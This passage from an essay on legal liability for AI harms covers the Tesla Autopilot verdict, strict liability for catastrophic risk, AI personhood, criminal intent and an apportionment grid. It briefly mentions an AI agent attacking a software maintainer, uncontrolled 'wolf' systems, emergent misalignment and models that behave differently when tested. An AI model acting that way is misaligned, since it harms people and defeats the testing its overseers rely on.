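A court that finds several parties at fault can divide the damages between them. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went straight through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

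In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found the driver, McGee, 67% responsible for the crash and Tesla 33% responsible. It valued the harm at $129 million, so Tesla's share was $42.57 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million, even though the jury found the driver twice as responsible. Tesla said it would appeal, so the final amount may be different.

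The claimants argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways but let drivers use it on other roads, and had encouraged them to trust it too much. A jury can judge claims about limits and advertising, so the claimants didn't have to explain the software's every decision. The result also differs from the criminal case over Elaine Herzberg's death, in which the driver was the only defendant. A civil jury can find a distracted driver mostly at fault and still make the company pay damages.

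But no experiment could show that Tesla's share of the fault was 33% rather than 40%, a difference of about $9 million. In some places each defendant owes only its own share, so the victim can't collect the full amount if one of them has no money. Under joint and several liability, she can collect all of it from any defendant able to pay, and that defendant then has to pursue the others for their shares.

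### Weil's case for strict liability

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) argues that negligence law gives AI companies too little reason to be careful. A claimant has to identify a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take. But nobody yet knows how to make advanced systems reliably safe, so a company can take every known precaution and still expose the public to a large risk.

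Suppose a company would earn $50 million by releasing a model now instead of next year. It has taken all the usual precautions, but there is still a 1% chance that the model will do $10 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $100 million. Under negligence, the company would probably owe nothing, so it makes money by going ahead. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $100 million to earn $50 million, so it has a reason to wait or look for new precautions.

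This doesn't work if the company can't pay. If it has only $2 billion, its expected bill falls to $20 million, and releasing the model is profitable again. And after a large enough catastrophe, there might be no court in which to sue. Weil therefore wants companies to carry insurance and courts to award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse.

Suppose a company's reckless tests carry a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The expected cost is $1 million. The same recklessness also has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a small accident first. If the company had to pay $100 million in punitive damages for the small accident, its expected payment would be $1 million, which equals the expected cost of the disaster it risked inflicting on others.

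It is hard to see how a jury would arrive at a probability of one in a million. Experts' estimates of such probabilities differ by factors of a thousand, and the award would vary by as much. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, so a company that did $1 million of actual damage would be unlikely to pay $100 million.

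Another objection is that strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it does but doesn't reward it for the good. If the maker of the breast cancer scanner had to compensate every woman whose cancer the scanner missed, while radiologists had to pay only when they were careless, the scanner might become so expensive that the hospital would go back to its radiologists, who missed more cancers.

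American courts also tend to reserve strict liability for activities that are uncommon and stay very dangerous even when people are careful. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so Weil's argument is stronger for the few companies that train the most powerful models, or let them carry out hacking tasks, than for a clinic that rents one. According to DT Next, law professor Bryan Choi has observed that lawmakers held early aviation to the same strict standard. After comparing the alternatives, Ramakrishnan would still develop negligence law for these models rather than replace it.

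### Legal persons, agents and dogs

If AI systems increasingly act on their own, should the law treat them as persons? David Danks suggested that some of them might need a form of legal personhood so that they could carry insurance. But people harmed by an artificial person with no money would gain little by suing it, and a company might welcome the chance to shift blame onto it.

The law professor Daniel Gervais and the Stanford fellow John Nay think the law can manage without AI personhood. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* explains that they separate three things people tend to conflate when debating the issue. Status concerns whether something is a legal person. Attribution concerns whom the law treats as having acted or intended something. Governance covers liability rules, regulation and insurance. They argue that attribution "can operate without status", so a court can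 treat what an AI system did as a company's act without giving the system any rights or duties. Insurance doesn't require personhood either, since the company can buy the policy.

Courts already infer people's intentions from their conduct, and attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay suggest five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional: how far it went beyond what a person directed, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its makers designed it to win people's trust, how opaque it is, and where people use it. These factors are not yet law, and they leave open which of several companies should answer for the conduct. Margaret's chatbot may score highly for trust and for its medical setting, but she still wouldn't know whether to sue the clinics or the developer.

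A group at Harvard approaches the problem through dogs. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes how Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and how "domesticated", meaning how responsive they are to an accountable person or organisation:

- A Pomeranian is low-risk and has an owner. New York City's chatbot for businesses, which wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of workers' tips, is their example.
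- A pit bull is dangerous but has an owner, like a system that decides which emergency patients to treat first.
- A fox is low-risk and has no owner, like an open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed.
- A wolf is dangerous and beyond anyone's control.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock points out that someone bitten by a Pomeranian can sue its owner, but someone bitten by a wolf has no one to sue. Medieval England dealt with its wolves by killing them. By this analogy, Margaret's chatbot is a pit bull, which has owners who can be sued, and the clinics are among them.

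Comparing AI systems to animals is useful because it shows that responsibility depends partly on whether anyone can find the owner, as with the OpenClaw agent that attacked matplotlib's maintainer. The comparison with wolves is weaker, because somebody built and released any AI system that is now out of control, even if the victim can't find that person or prove a case against them.

### Why crimes are harder to prove

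Mondaq's *Artificial Guilt?* explains that in a criminal case, a prosecutor generally has to prove both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, such as intent or knowledge. The prosecutor has to prove these beyond reasonable doubt, while Margaret's civil claim only has to be more likely true than not.

The manager who launched the chatbot wanted patients to get the right dose, so a prosecutor might try to prove recklessness rather than intent. Recklessness usually means she knew about a serious and unjustified risk and ignored it. But the same model can answer the same question differently on different days, so testing may not have revealed the problem. If the chatbot gets one answer in a thousand wrong, it will answer all 100 test questions correctly about 90% of the time (0.999^100). A manager who saw 100 correct answers can truthfully say she didn't know. She may still have been negligent,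 because 100 questions are too few for a product with 200,000 patients.

The case would change if a pharmacist had emailed her about two wrong doses and she had left the chatbot running. Someone who deliberately uses AI to commit fraud is easier to prosecute, because his own intention is enough regardless of how the model works.

Prosecuting the company doesn't remove the difficulty. A court can attribute an employee's knowledge to her employer only if some employee has that knowledge, and in a long supply chain each person may know only a harmless part of the facts. Gervais and Nay's functional idea of intent could fill the gap, though it is more attractive for a contract dispute than for a crime. Convicting a company of intending something that none of its people intended or foresaw would remove much of the difference between a conviction and a demand for payment.

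In Italy, a decree in force since 30 September 2026 makes it a crime to omit mandatory safeguards or human oversight for high-risk AI systems if the omission endangers life or safety, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. A prosecutor can then focus on the missing safeguard instead of on what the model was going to do. But the EU has postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so there may be few mandatory safeguards before then.

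### Hilbert's grid

Hilbert tries to organise all these routes around the human choices in machine learning. He argues that every learning system starts with a goal somebody chose, and he follows the later choices through five layers: the objective, training, deployment, the user's instructions, and care after release. At each layer he asks who made the choice (attribution), whether it caused a foreseeable kind of harm (causation), and how much of the responsibility that person or company should bear (apportionment).

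Here is the grid for Margaret's overdose, with some extra facts and invented percentages:

| Layer | Attribution | Causation | Apportionment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | The developer rewarded answers that people rated as helpful | Perhaps, if this favoured a confident answer over "ask your pharmacist" | 5% |
| Training | The developer knew that the model sometimes got doses wrong, and mentioned it only in a long technical document | Yes, since a clear warning might have stopped the clinics from using it for doses | 15% |
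| Deployment | The clinics let the chatbot answer questions about doses without checking prescriptions | Yes, since a check would have caught the error | 50% |
| User's instructions | Margaret asked an ordinary question | No, since she used the chatbot as the clinics had invited her to | 0% |
| Care after release | The clinics had received two complaints about wrong doses and done nothing | Yes, since they could have switched the feature off | 30% |

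If Margaret's injury costs $400,000, the developer owes $80,000 and the clinics owe $320,000. A prominent warning from the developer would move some of its share to the clinics. If Margaret had tricked the chatbot into ignoring its safeguards, she would bear some of the loss herself.

The grid would be harder to apply if a nurse had passed on the chatbot's answer. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* describes three ways to treat clinicians who use AI. The law could shield them when they reasonably rely on a certified system, but this gives them less reason to check it. It could treat AI as a tool and leave clinicians fully liable, but this lets developers and hospitals shift risks they control onto clinicians. Or a common fund could compensate patients without requiring proof of fault, but this may weaken the incentive to be careful. Under the second option,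 the nurse would become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

The grid is good at stopping people from looking only at the model or only at the last person to touch it. The last row is especially useful because the clinics' response to the complaints has nothing to do with how a neural network works. But the grid doesn't produce the percentages. Hilbert accepts that courts have to set the shares by a rule and can't calculate them as precise probabilities.

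He also claims too much for his "chain" of human intentions, which he says is never broken in current systems. It is true that somebody chose each system's objective. That shows where to look for a responsible person, but not that the search will find one. With emergent misalignment in 2024, for instance, the chain is intact, but the harm wasn't of a foreseeable kind, which Hilbert's own second question requires. (Hilbert discloses that he has given expert testimony in lawsuits about social media algorithms and AI. This is no reason to reject the framework, but readers should know it.)

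Hilbert identifies four gaps in existing law. The first is the supply chain, where each company's contribution is hard to prove. He suggests borrowing from American rules for cleaning up toxic waste or from the vaccine compensation fund. The cleanup rules make each contributor liable for the whole cost unless it can show that its share was smaller. A tax on every dose pays for the vaccine fund, which makes roughly 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government doesn't find that the vaccine caused the injury.

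The second gap is opacity, and his remedy resembles the EU's. If a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, the court would presume the system was defective, and the company would have to show it took adequate care.

The third is what happens after release. Product liability has traditionally depended on whether the product was defective when the maker sold it. But if the developer updates its model in March and the chatbot starts confusing "daily" with "weekly" in April, someone needs a clear duty to notice.

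The fourth is time, since Margaret's lawsuit could take years while the chatbot goes on answering questions. Hilbert points out that public institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute can test models but can't order a recall, while existing regulators can do so only in their own fields. He proposes a specialised agency, modelled partly on the American drug regulator, that could require approval before some high-risk systems are released. This is a bigger change than his claim that the framework is "already mostly built" suggests.

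### What a judgment can achieve

Liability can get Margaret her $400,000 if she can afford to sue and the defendants can pay. It can also make the clinics more careful, because a $50,000 precaution costs far less than one such award. The effect is weaker when few victims sue. If only one in 20 did, the clinics' expected bill would fall from $800,000 a year to $40,000, and skipping the precaution would save them money again.

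A legal case often ends without establishing who was to blame. Strict liability doesn't require proof of fault, and a company can settle without admitting anything. Even the verdict in *Benavides*, which put 33% of the responsibility for the crash on Tesla, didn't identify which people at the company had behaved badly. Finding that out takes an inquiry with the power to question them, like the one into Robodebt.

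Money also can't bring back Naibel Benavides, and it would be useless after the kind of disaster Weil has in mind. Where harm is irreversible, rules that apply beforehand may protect people better than damages paid afterwards. Hilbert gives the example of aircraft hijacking. The United States had dozens a year until it introduced compulsory passenger screening in 1973, and then almost none. Screening worked because officials knew what to look for, which is less true of people checking a model that behaves differently when tested.

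Engineers also can't learn from a court order how to build a reliable model. After paying its $80,000, the developer still doesn't know how to stop its model from occasionally writing "day" instead of "week". But it has a reason to pay for research on the problem and to insist that clinics look up the dose elsewhere in the meantime.
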